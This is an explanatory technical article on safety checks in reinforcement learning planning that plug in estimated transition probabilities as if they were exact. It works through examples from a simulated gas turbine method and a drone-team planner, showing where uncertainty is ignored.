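# Safety checks that treat estimated transition probabilities as exact, and when they fail

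## Planning with estimated probabilities: what a safety check computes

In automated planning, a safety check is a test that a plan must pass before a machine carries it out. A common kind uses a model of how the machine's actions change the world to compute the probability that the plan ends in damage, and approves the plan if that probability is below a fixed limit. The numbers in the model are usually estimated from data, sometimes very little. The computed probability is only as accurate as these estimates, but many checks don't account for possible errors in them.

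### Markov decision processes and where their numbers come from

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function $P$, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Some papers call these transition probabilities the transition measure. Most versions add a reward function that scores each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, but a policy may also depend on the history or choose at random.

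Three states are enough to model a robot that has to cross a gully: the near side, the far side, and the bottom, which the robot cannot climb out of. From the near side, it can cross by a plank or drive the long way round. If crossing by the plank succeeds 98 times in 100, the transition probabilities for that action are 0.98 to the far side and 0.02 to the bottom.

Once $P$ and a policy $\pi$ are fixed, the failure probability is a matter of calculation. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, take over a definition from earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki: the risk $\rho^\pi(s)$ of a policy from state $s$ is the probability that the run ends in an error state, where control stops with damage or injury. It equals 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. Everywhere else, for a policy that names one action per state,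 it is the average of the risks of the next states:

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,\pi(s),s')\,\rho^\pi(s')$$

Planners solve such equations by starting from rough values and updating them until they barely change. We can work out the robot's risk by hand. It is 2% for one crossing and $1-0.98^2$, or about 4%, for a round trip.

All of this takes $P$ as given. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) say in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the assumption of precisely known probabilities often doesn't hold in practice. Somebody then has to estimate them. The simplest method is counting. If the robot has crossed 100 times and fallen twice, the estimated probability of falling is 2/100. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. Badings and colleagues warn that it introduces statistical errors, especially when the data set is small, and that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small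 changes in the probabilities.

The other method starts from a belief, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, which the program updates as data arrive. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition function as a random quantity with belief $\beta$ and write $p$ for its mean. Replacing each unknown probability with its mean gives a single MDP, the average model. Suppose the belief about the plank initially treats every fall probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $f$ falls in $n$ crossings, the belief's mean is $(f+1)/(n+2)$, a formula that goes back to Laplace. Two falls in 100 crossings then give 3/102, about 2.9%.

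Either way the result is a point estimate: one number for each transition, with no statement of how far off it may be.

### Learning where a mistake can be final

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its policy by acting and observing the rewards. It ordinarily learns what an action does by trying it, often choosing actions partly at random. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can cause constant crashes on a helicopter hovering task, because a program that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. Safe exploration is the attempt to learn about an environment while keeping serious harm unlikely during learning as well as afterward.

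Moldovan and Abbeel observe that most guarantees for trial-and-error exploration require an ergodic environment, one in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Their robot helicopter violates this assumption because it cannot recover on its own after a crash. They note that a human novice lifts the helicopter barely off the ground before putting it straight back down, staying low enough that cutting the engine would still land it. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, similarly object that nearly all of decision theory assumes later gains can make up for early errors, whereas a self-driving car does not make up for a deadly crash by driving more carefully afterwards.

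Caution alone does not solve this. In Liaw and Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action has unbounded benefit and the other unbounded harm, and the learner can only guess which is which before acting. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) takes the similar view that safe exploration is almost impossible if the model of the environment is completely unknown.

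So the program has to get some knowledge without running the dangerous trial, and an estimated model is one way to supply it. If data gathered safely already indicate that an action tends to end in a crash, the program doesn't have to crash to find out. But exploration means taking actions that the program has rarely or never taken, and its probability estimates are worst for those actions.

### Chance, and doubt about the chances

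Planning with estimated probabilities involves two kinds of uncertainty. In an example from *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021), a person can bet on one side of a coin, say heads, winning a million dollars if right and losing a million if wrong. The coin is either fair or lands heads 99 times in 100, and the bettor thinks the two equally likely. The result of the next flip is a matter of chance, called aleatoric uncertainty, and no number of earlier flips will settle it. The bettor's uncertainty about which coin it is, called estimation or epistemic uncertainty, would shrink with more flips, since a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. García and Fernández's survey calls the two kinds inherent and parameter uncertainty.

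Averaged over the two coins, the probability of heads is 74.5% and the expected gain is $490,000. For a single flip, the odds are the same as with a coin known to land heads 74.5% of the time, but over several flips they differ. With the known coin, the chance of winning five or fewer of ten bets, and so failing to come out ahead, is about 8%. With the mystery coin it is about 31%, because if the coin is fair, it is fair for all ten flips.

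Ambiguity aversion is a preference for plans that do well under all or most plausible models, not just under the average or best-guess one. An ambiguity-averse bettor may turn the bet down because, under one of two equally plausible models, it has an expected gain of zero and loses a million dollars half the time. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives one formal version of ambiguity aversion, which treats the transition probabilities as random variables.

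Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with ordinary caution about chance, but a planner can have one without the other. García and Fernández's survey reproduces an example of Heger's in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving aside a small term that both share. The first can return as little as 44, while the second always returns at least 310. A planner that maximises the worst case picks the second, giving up one point of expected return to avoid the bad outcome. But it considers only outcomes to which the model assigns some probability. If the bad outcome does not appear in the data, its estimated probability is zero. The worst-case planner then picks the first policy, as a planner maximising expected return would, provided that policy's other possible returns are all above 310.

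*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) describes ignoring uncertainty about the model's parameters as a frequent practical problem with MDPs, including risk-averse ones. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) discusses the opposite combination, in which the objective takes the expected value within each MDP and so is risk-neutral toward chance outcomes.

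### The plug-in check

The kind of check at issue has three steps.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, from counts or as the mean of a belief. Call the result $\hat P$.
2. Compute the plan's failure probability $\hat\rho$ in the MDP that has $\hat P$ as its transition function, as if $\hat P$ were the truth.
3. Approve the plan if $\hat\rho\le L$, where $L$ is the risk limit.

This is called a plug-in check because statisticians speak of "plugging in" an estimate where a formula calls for an unknown quantity. Some versions limit expected harm instead of a probability, which changes little besides the second step. Given the right $P$, the check would give exactly the right answer. But the amount of data affects the estimate in step 1 and has no separate effect on the later steps. Moldovan and Abbeel criticized two earlier exploration methods for this in 2012, saying that the methods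 relied on the best estimate and ignored its uncertainty.

Suppose the robot has crossed one plank 20 times and a bridge 2,000 times, and has never fallen from either. The risk limit is 1%. The estimated probability of a fall is 0/20 for the plank and 0/2,000 for the bridge. Both estimates are zero, so both routes pass the check, and the planner will choose the plank if it is shorter.

If the true probability of falling from the plank is $p$, then 20 clean crossings in a row have probability $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p=1-0.05^{1/20}$, or about 13.9%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, because with any higher fall probability, 20 clean crossings in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The same calculation for the bridge gives 0.15%.

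| | Plank | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings without a fall | 20 | 2,000 |
| Estimated fall probability | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict of the plug-in check at a 1% limit | approve | approve |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence, one crossing | 13.9% | 0.15% |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence, ten crossings | 78% | 1.5% |

Suilen and colleagues note that estimation errors may accumulate along a path through a learned model. In the last row they accumulate quickly, while the estimate for ten crossings remains $10\times 0=0$. Even the bridge no longer meets the 1% limit if the robot has to cross it ten times.

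An estimate of zero can also only be too low, never too high. If a plank's true fall probability is 5%, five times the limit, the robot still has a 36% chance of crossing it 20 times without falling. When the data include some failures, the estimate may be too high or too low. An overestimate that makes the check reject an acceptable plan is also a problem, but the robot stays on the near side and doesn't risk a fall.

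Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of clinical studies, warns that a treatment may have a side effect even when a study finds no cases of it. For samples above 30, it recommends the "rule of three", which sets the 95% upper limit on the probability of an event at $3/n$ when none of $n$ patients has had it. For 2,000 crossings, this again gives 0.15%.

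Using the mean of a belief instead of raw counts helps with the plank and the bridge, but the check still treats an estimate as exact. Laplace's formula gives a fall probability of 1/22, about 4.5%, for the plank and 1/2,002 for the bridge, so the check now rejects the plank and passes the bridge. A second bridge with 90 falls in 2,000 crossings would have a mean of 91/2,002, which is also exactly 1/22. The belief about the plank leaves a one-in-twenty chance that its fall probability exceeds 13%, while the belief about the second bridge leaves the same chance that its fall probability exceeds a value slightly above 5%. If the limit were 5%, the check would approve both the plank and the second bridge.

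### What a guarantee has to state

A provable guarantee concerns the true failure probability $\rho$, but the plug-in check computes only the estimate $\hat\rho$. The guarantee has to take roughly this form: under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every plan that the check approves has $\rho\le L$.

$L$ limits the chance that an approved plan fails, and $\delta$ limits the chance that the data were misleading and the first limit does not hold. With $L$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, the overall chance of failure can be nearly 6%, so it makes little sense to combine a strict risk limit with the customary 95% confidence.

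The standard approach replaces the point estimate with a confidence set, a set of models built from the data to contain the true one with probability $1-\delta$. The check then compares $L$ with the highest failure probability of any model in the set. If the set contains the true model, the true failure probability cannot be higher than this. Badings and colleagues describe the usual construction, which puts an error margin around each estimated probability and divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all the transitions. They call the result a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

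To certify a single crossing at a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the robot needs 299 crossings without a fall, and to certify ten crossings together at the same limit it needs 2,981. If the model has 100 such actions, each tried 20 times without failure, and the 95% confidence must cover all of them together, the upper limit for each rises from 14% to 32%. General-purpose error margins are looser. Hoeffding's inequality, which Badings and colleagues discuss and call typically very conservative in practice, gives 27% for the plank alone, compared with 14%. It also requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to a plank that is slowly rotting.

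Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) provide a theorem of the required kind in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. It guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an agent moving over terrain of unknown safety is in a safe state at every time step, including while it learns. The theorem explicitly assumes a limited kind of measurement noise, a starting set of states known to be safe, a known bound on how fast safety and reward can change from place to place, and a condition on the estimator that the designer can choose to satisfy. It also assumes that the transition function is known and deterministic, so the agent knows exactly where each move will take it but has to find out whether the ground there is safe. The robot at the gully has a different problem, because it knows that the bottom is bad but doesn't know the probability of ending up there.

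## A gas turbine simulation: safety predicted by regression (2008)

Operators want as much power as they can get from a gas turbine, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to vibrate. Engineers call this humming, and when it is heavy it damages the machine. A program that learns the best setting from experience needs data from high output too, and usually nobody can tell it exactly where the danger begins. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed a way to collect such data without damaging the turbine, and tried it on a small simulation. All four authors worked at Siemens, which builds gas turbines. Their method is one of the two that Moldovan and Abbeel later criticized for ignoring the uncertainty of an estimate.

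### BurnSim

The simulation, called BurnSim, describes the turbine by its fuel supply $f$, which takes values from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and its humming $h$. At each step the controller decreases the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or increases it by 0.05. The new fuel level then determines the new humming and the reward:

$$h_{t+1}=\max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)\qquad r_t=4f_{t+1}^2-\left(\frac{h_{t+1}-f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

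BurnSim is deterministic. The humming grows at every step when the fuel level is above 0.5 and shrinks to a floor of $f/5$ when it is below 0.5. The first term of the reward increases with power, and the second subtracts a penalty for humming above the floor. A reward below −1 represents damage.

Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.9 with humming 2. The reward for being there is about 3.1, close to the highest that BurnSim ever pays. If the controller now cuts the fuel at every step, this happens:

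| Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 3.11 |
| 0.85 | 3.40 | 2.47 |
| 0.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 | 8.16 | −0.32 |
| 0.70 | 11.42 | −3.13 |
| 0.50 (four steps later) | 19.60 | −14.22 |

The reward falls below −1 at the fourth cut, and by the time the fuel is down to 0.5, the humming has grown by a factor of about 9.8. No other sequence of actions would have kept the reward above −1. Cutting at every step gives the lowest possible humming, so the humming is at least 11.42 after four steps. Even at the maximum fuel of 0.95, where the first term of the reward is largest, that much humming gives a reward of −1.44.

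The patent on the method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), gives a more extreme example. If the controller starts from zero and increases the fuel at every step, the turbine reaches fuel 0.95 with humming 3.35. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel immediately, the humming still reaches 59.14, with a reward of −138.45.

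### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

Hans and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward is below the threshold, and an action fatal in a given state if it can cause such a transition. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. For example, the state with fuel 0.9 and humming 2 is supercritical.

A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one of its actions is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. At fuel 0.85 and humming 1, for example, cutting the fuel still saves the turbine, but keeping the fuel constant raises the humming to 1.7, which is too high to bring down in time. All other states are safe. The method requires that a safe policy exist and that exploration start in a safe state.

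### The backup policy and the lowest reward to come

The first of the method's two main parts is a backup policy, which takes over when the turbine enters an unknown state and brings it back to a known one. A plant already in operation usually has a controller that can do this. For BurnSim, Hans and colleagues wrote a simple one that increases the fuel at 0.4 or below and decreases it otherwise, so the turbine settles just under 0.5 and the humming dies down.

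The second part, the safety function, predicts the lowest reward that will occur if the program tries an action and then hands over to the backup policy. Whenever the program explores, it records the state, the action and the lowest reward that occurred before the turbine returned to a known state. To assess a new action, the program fits a quadratic surface in fuel and humming to the ten nearest records by least squares and evaluates it at the new point. If the predicted minimum is −1 or higher, the program tries the action.

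Some plants have no suitable controller, and then the program has to learn a backup policy from data. Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the expected sum of rewards, and a sum can hide a disaster. Rewards of 3, 3 and −2 add up to more than 1, 1 and 1, but the first sequence contains a fatal transition. Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation, the standard equation for the value of an action, so that it tracks the lowest reward instead:

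$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\min_{s'}\,\min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'}Q_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

For each possible next state $s'$, the equation takes the smaller of the reward $R^a_{s,s'}$ for getting there and the highest minimum reward the controller can still secure from there. The outer minimum then picks the worst next state. The backup policy chooses the action with the highest $Q_{\min}$. Minus infinity everywhere also solves the equation, so the calculation starts from plus infinity, which makes the first pass use the observed rewards.

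The patent's text describes a different criterion from the equation above, the expected value of the minimum. The two are the same in BurnSim because nothing is random, but they could differ a lot in a real plant. If an action leads to a minimum of 1 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01, its expected minimum is 0.89, well above the threshold, whereas the equation gives −10.

### Exploring by levels

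Hans and colleagues considered the problem essentially solved with these two parts, but they added a rule to keep the program from exploring outward too quickly. The program first runs the backup policy alone until the turbine settles, and assigns level 0 to every state on the way. From each of these states, it then tries every action that passes the safety function. If an action leads to a new state, that state gets level 1, and the backup policy takes over there. Any new states the backup policy passes through get the same level as the state before them. The program starts trying actions from level 1 states only when it has none left to try at level 0, and it treats later levels the same way. As a result, it usually has records from nearby states when it assesses an action.

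The program also has to find a route to the next state with untried actions. One version searches a graph of recorded transitions. The other version groups similar states, estimates the transition probabilities between the groups from its records, and solves the resulting MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching the target.

The published method explicitly estimates transition probabilities only for this route planning. Its safety function predicts a reward directly from earlier rewards, so Moldovan and Abbeel's description of the method as gauging safety by the best estimate of the transition measure is only loosely accurate. Their objection still applies, because the safety function produces a single best guess and the program compares it with a limit as if it were exact.

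### Two experiments

In the first experiment, the program used the simple controller as its backup policy and the graph to find routes. To keep the graph small, BurnSim rounded the humming to the nearest 1/50 after every step. According to the patent, this rounding changes the problem itself and would not be possible on a real machine.

In the second, the program learnt its backup policy from 324 transitions that a teacher demonstrated, and found its routes by reinforcement learning on grouped states. Hans and colleagues then computed control policies from the collected data using dynamic programming and neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains a neural network to predict the value of each action.

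| | Given backup policy | Learnt backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps | about 52,000 | about 98,000 |
| Fatal transitions | none | none |
| Average reward, dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Average reward, neural fitted Q-iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Average reward of the optimal policy | 1.166 | 1.166 |

For comparison, leaving the fuel at 0.5 with the humming at its minimum would give a reward of exactly 1 per step. So the program gathered enough data to find the optimum and never damaged the simulated turbine.

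The second run covered a smaller area because the learnt backup policy reduced the humming more slowly than the given controller did. The program therefore recorded lower minimum rewards and rejected actions sooner. In this case, a poor backup policy made the check stricter, and the only drawback was less exploration.

Two runs of one deterministic simulation with two state variables are weak evidence for a safety method, even if they contain many steps, because the steps are not independent trials. The experiments also left out the randomness that makes probabilities hard to estimate.

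### Where the uncertainty drops out

The quadratic surface has six coefficients, which the program fits to ten records by default. Ten records are enough to estimate a rough error margin, but the method does not compute one. A predicted minimum of −0.9 therefore passes whether the records around it agree closely or scatter widely. If the positions of the ten records make the fit numerically unstable, the program adds more distant records.

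The fit can go wrong even with perfect data, because the program also uses it for actions that it has never tried. For example, under BurnSim's formulas, with the given backup policy and a humming of 1.3, the lowest rewards to come are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.13 when starting from fuel levels of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. A quadratic curve through these values predicts −0.42 at fuel 0.85, which passes the check. The true value is −1.19, and at that point no policy can prevent the damage. Each extra 0.05 of fuel adds another factor to the growth of the humming on the way down, so the lowest reward drops faster than the curve predicts, and the next fuel level looks safer than it is. The actual method uses ten neighbours in two dimensions, so its numbers would differ, and it had no such accident in either experiment. But if the program extrapolates toward higher fuel, one would expect it to overestimate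 safety in the same way.

The minimum in the altered Bellman equation has a different weakness. An outcome that has not yet occurred does not affect the result, as with the plank after its 20 clean crossings.

This weakness cannot show up in BurnSim, because the simulation is deterministic. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, point out that a single observation is enough to know a transition fully if the system is known to be deterministic, while the same number of observations leaves more doubt in a random system. One trial of an action in BurnSim can therefore settle whether it leads directly to damage. The definitions of fatal and supercritical actions do not allow even a small probability of damage, and on a machine with random behaviour, no finite number of trials can show that the probability is exactly zero.

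The learnt backup policy treats untried actions differently from the safety function. The method sets $Q_{\min}$ to minus infinity for every action that the teacher had not tried in a given state, so the policy can never choose that action there. Applying the same rule to exploration would prevent the agent from trying anything new. The safety function therefore has to extrapolate to some untried actions, which is why the error in its extrapolation matters so much.

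At the end of their paper, Hans and colleagues listed estimating the safety function's error as an open question, along with analysing the grouped-state version for random systems. A guarantee would need a margin below the predicted minimum that covers the error with a stated probability, and a justified assumption about how quickly the lowest reward can change between neighbouring states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* makes this kind of assumption about an unknown safety constraint, using a Gaussian process, a form of regression that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. It proves that its algorithm explores the entire safely reachable part of the MDP.

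### How much the backup controller can carry

The 2008 method can reasonably be defended because the program tries only one new action at a time before returning control to the existing plant controller, which may have run safely for years. The program therefore doesn't have to predict the outcome of a long, unfamiliar plan. If the controller can recover from almost anything a single action can do, errors in the regression rarely matter.

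How well this works depends on how far the program has already moved from normal operation. The controller's record comes from the states where the plant usually runs, but exploration by levels gradually takes the turbine into other states. From fuel 0.9 and humming 2, the given BurnSim controller cuts the fuel at every step, as it should, and the turbine still suffers damage. The method therefore uses regression to predict, before each new action, whether the controller could still recover afterwards.

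A learnt backup policy offers less assurance. The policy in the second experiment has values only for states that the teacher visited, and in any other state it copies the action of the nearest visited one. In one region, at fuel levels from 0.65 to 0.85 with very little humming, it increases the fuel when it should reduce it. According to the patent, this is not a problem because the turbine can never enter that region. The inventors could be sure of that because they knew BurnSim's equations, but the operators of a real plant would have to learn its dynamics from data.

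### Real turbines

Hans and colleagues ended their paper by saying they aimed to apply the method to a real plant. Siemens has put learning controllers on real turbines. According to Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a controller called GT-ACO cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 20% within two minutes of taking over from an expert's manual setting, and needed a few weeks of learning on each turbine. Siemens' *Maschinenlernen* (2017), a profile of two of GT-ACO's developers, reports pilot operation in the United States and South Korea. One of them, Udluft, who also co-wrote the 2008 paper, says there that a turbine would have had to run for about 100 years to supply as much data as reinforcement learning usually needed at the time. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes a later product that also runs a policy trained on recorded data. None of these accounts mentions the safety function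 or exploration by levels, so they are not evidence that the 2008 method ever ran on a turbine.

The researchers also worked on uncertainty. Also in 2008, Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz derived confidence intervals for an action's value from the uncertainty of the estimated transition probabilities and rewards, in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*. Hans continued this work in his doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (2014), but the thesis lists the safe exploration paper only as related work that it does not cover.

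A later Siemens patent comes closer to both exploration on a running turbine and a plug-in check. In *Method for the computerized control and/or regulation of a technical system* (Brummel, Dull and colleagues, 2018), an exploration rule proposes a small change to the regular control action, and a simulation model, typically a neural network trained on recorded data, predicts the turbine's next states. The controller makes the change only if the predicted humming and emissions stay within fixed limits. Otherwise, it can carry out its regular action. When several changes pass, operators who put safety first can have the system pick the one whose predicted states stay furthest from the limits. That leaves some room for error, but the patent does not relate the distance to the model's accuracy, and it reports no experiment.

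## A drone planner: risk estimated by simulated flights (2011 and 2012)

The other method that Moldovan and Abbeel criticized came from an MIT group working on teams of drones. It is a plug-in check in the full sense because it computes a failure probability in a model, whereas the turbine method compared a predicted reward with a limit. *UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models* (Geramifard, Redding and colleagues, 2011) uses a fixed model. In a sequel, *Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning* (2012), the same group, joined by Joshua Joseph, let the program estimate part of the model from its own flights. Both papers use only simulated flights.

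### The planner and the learner

A baseline planner assigns the tasks. For larger missions, this is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which the drones bid for tasks. It is fast because it ignores chance. *Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture* (Geramifard, Redding and How, 2013), a journal version of the work, gives the example of a move that succeeds 80% of the time and earns a reward of 100, which the planner treats as a move that always succeeds and earns 80. A drone can't bid for a series of tasks if it lacks the fuel to complete them and return to base.

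A learner then tries to improve on the planner. One version uses Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, it shifts the estimate toward what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The drones follow the planner at first. The program counts how many times they have followed the planner's suggestion in each state. The learner chooses the action in that state with a probability equal to this count divided by a constant, up to 1. If the constant is 20, the learner chooses with probability 1/4 after five such moves and always chooses after twenty.

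The other version is an actor-critic method, which stores a separate preference for each action. It starts with higher preferences for the planner's actions, and the program lowers an action's preference whenever the safety check rejects that action.

### Counting simulated crashes

Before the drones carry out an action that the learner has chosen, the check does the following:

1. Simulate the action in the model, starting from the current state.
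2. Continue the simulated flight with the planner choosing every later action, until a drone reaches a forbidden state, the mission ends or $H$ steps have passed.
3. Repeat this $M$ times and take the share of flights that reached a forbidden state as the estimated risk $\hat\rho$.
4. Approve the action if $\hat\rho$ is below the limit $L$. Otherwise, carry out the planner's action instead.

As with the turbine, the program checks one unfamiliar action at a time and assumes that a trusted policy takes over afterwards. If it rejects an action, it uses the planner's own action instead, which does not have to pass the check. Geramifard and colleagues assume that the planner's policy is safe according to the model. If it isn't, rejecting an action may not make the drones any safer.

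The risk estimate also leaves out any crash after the horizon $H$, so a short horizon can only lower the estimate. None of the papers gives the value of $H$ used in the experiments.

### The 2011 results

The first test is a small grid in which a drone must fly from one corner to the opposite corner, avoiding cells that destroy it. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it into a random free neighbouring cell. A planner whose model leaves out the wind takes the shortest path, close to the danger zones, and completes the mission 29% of the time. The optimal policy makes wider turns and succeeds 80% of the time. In the model without wind, the short path never fails, so a check based on that model would approve a plan that actually fails 71% of the time.

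In the second test, two drones fly between points on a network to collect rewards, some available only at certain times. They must be back at base within ten steps. Every move uses one unit of fuel, and each time a drone has a 5% chance of burning the fuel without moving. If a drone runs out of fuel or is away from base at the end, the mission loses 800 points. Geramifard and colleagues count both outcomes as failures and label the failure rate in their charts as the probability of a crash.

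| System | Crash rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic alone | 93% | −139 |
| Sarsa alone | 92% | −145 |
| Planner alone | 26% | 451 |
| Planner, actor-critic and check | 20% | 518 |
| Planner, Sarsa and check | 18% | 585 |

The abstract claims an 8% reduction in risk, from the planner's 26% to 18%. But the learning systems' figures of 20% and 18% each come from only 60 runs, with 12 and 11 crashes. The 95% intervals for both run from roughly 10% to 30%, so they include the planner's 26%. According to the 2013 version, the Sarsa system's gain in performance over the planner was statistically significant, but its reduction in crashes was not.

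The 2011 paper presents the 5% movement failures as a test of the check's new ability to deal with chance. But according to Geramifard and colleagues in 2013, the model did not include these failures, so the check could not account for them. In a model where every move succeeds, one simulated flight is enough to determine whether a drone gets home. For an earlier experiment without movement failures, the group replaced the simulation with a faster test that gives identical answers, which was whether the drone had enough fuel for the shortest way back.

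Suppose a drone is five moves from base. If we leave aside the time limit, the probability that it runs out of fuel on the way home depends on the assumed failure rate as follows:

| Spare units of fuel | Every move succeeds | 5% of moves fail (true rate) | 40% of moves fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.6% | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.3% | 77% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4% | 58% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04% | 41% |

With the first model, the check approves all four cases. One spare unit of fuel would cut the true risk by a factor of about seven, but the check doesn't require the drone to keep one. The 40% in the last column is the failure rate that the group's fixed model assumed in 2012, when the error was in the opposite direction.

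### Estimating the noise

For the 2012 paper, the group separated the model from the planner so that the program could update the model and use it for both planning and checking. The program learns one number, the probability that a move goes wrong, which the paper calls noise.

In a new grid world with a true noise level of 20%, a conservative policy takes a long route to one goal, and an aggressive policy takes a route past a danger zone to another goal. The program starts with a noise estimate of 40% and follows the conservative policy, then switches to the aggressive one when the estimate drops below 25%. This adaptive system reached its final performance after about 4,000 moves, while Sarsa alone and the same system with a fixed model took 8,000 moves to reach the same level.

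The formula printed for the estimate, after $u$ unintended moves out of $n$ and with an initial weight $w$ of 100, is $(u+w)/(n+w)$. This can't be right, because it gives 100% before the first move instead of 40%. It would take about 1,500 moves to fall to 25%. The formula that fits the stated starting value is

$$\frac{u+0.4\,w}{n+w}$$

If the true noise level is 20%, $u$ is about $0.2n$, and the estimate reaches 25% after about 300 moves. The same possible misprint appears in a 2011 workshop version and in the journal article.

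The corrected formula is the mean of a belief, like Laplace's formula for the plank. It works as if the program had already seen 40 bad moves out of 100. When the mean reaches 25% after 300 moves, the belief's 95% range still runs from about 21% to 29%, with nearly even odds that the noise is above the switching point. But the program uses only the mean and changes policy immediately.

Ignoring the spread does little harm here because the program pools all of its moves into one estimate, which starts out pessimistic and heavily weighted. If the true noise were 30%, the chance of the estimate ever dropping below 25% would be less than 1 in 2,000. With an initial weight of 5 instead of 100, four undisturbed moves at the start would trigger the switch, and at 30% noise that happens 24% of the time. The protection therefore depends on the designers choosing a large weight, which the method does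 not ensure.

### More crashes with a better model

Geramifard and colleagues then repeated the two-drone mission with a true failure rate of 5% per move. They added a conservative version of the planner, which holds back three units of fuel for each drone and releases them only if it cannot find a plan without them. The aggressive version is the 2011 planner, which plans with all the fuel.

| System | Crash rate, with reported margin | Average reward |
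|---|---|---|
| Sarsa alone | 84% ± 3.6 | 16 |
| Conservative planner | 0.2% ± 0.01 | 358 |
| Aggressive planner | 26.1% ± 0.4 | 452 |
| Planner, Sarsa and check, fixed model | 24% ± 4 | 468 |
| Planner, Sarsa and check, adaptive model | 20% ± 4 | 574 |

The paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals, but for the three learning systems the margins are about one standard error for 100 trials. A 95% interval for the crash rate would be about twice as wide, running from 16% to 32% for the fixed model and from 12% to 28% for the adaptive one. The data therefore don't show that adapting the model reduced crashes. The paper does report that the 22% gain in reward over the next best system is significant.

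The adaptive system crashed about 100 times as often as the conservative planner, even though it should have learned the noise level quickly. Training lasted 100,000 moves, and at 5% noise the estimate falls below 25% after about 75. From then on, the aggressive planner supplied the fallback actions, and that planner crashes in 26% of missions on its own. The switching rule uses only the noise level and doesn't compute how risky the mission is at that level. A drone that flies five moves home with no spare fuel has a 22.6% risk of crashing at 5% noise. If the program had applied its 20% limit to the aggressive planner's complete mission in an accurate model, it would have rejected the planner.

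The fixed model's 24% crash rate is harder to explain. The model assumed that 40% of moves fail, eight times the true rate, so the check should have rejected nearly everything that used up the reserve and kept the crash rate close to the conservative planner's 0.2%. The horizon $H$ may have been so short that the simulated flights ended before the fuel ran out, but Geramifard and colleagues don't discuss this.

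### Five flights per decision

In 2012, the check used $M=5$ simulated flights and a limit of 20%. A single crash in five flights gives an estimated risk of exactly 20%, which is not below the limit. An action therefore passes only if no flight crashes, and the workshop version describes the rule in those terms. If an action's crash probability in the model is $q$, it passes with probability $(1-q)^5$:

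| Crash probability in the model | Chance of passing the check |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

This is sampling error in the check, and it would occur even if the model were perfect. An action at the risk limit passes a third of the time, and one with half the permitted risk fails 41% of the time.

A dangerous action is also more likely to pass the check at least once if the learner keeps proposing it. The check simulates five new flights every time the learner proposes an action, and the Sarsa version keeps no record of earlier rejections. An action with a 50% crash probability has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once if the learner proposes it 22 times. This is less of a problem in the actor-critic version because each rejection makes the learner less likely to propose the action again.

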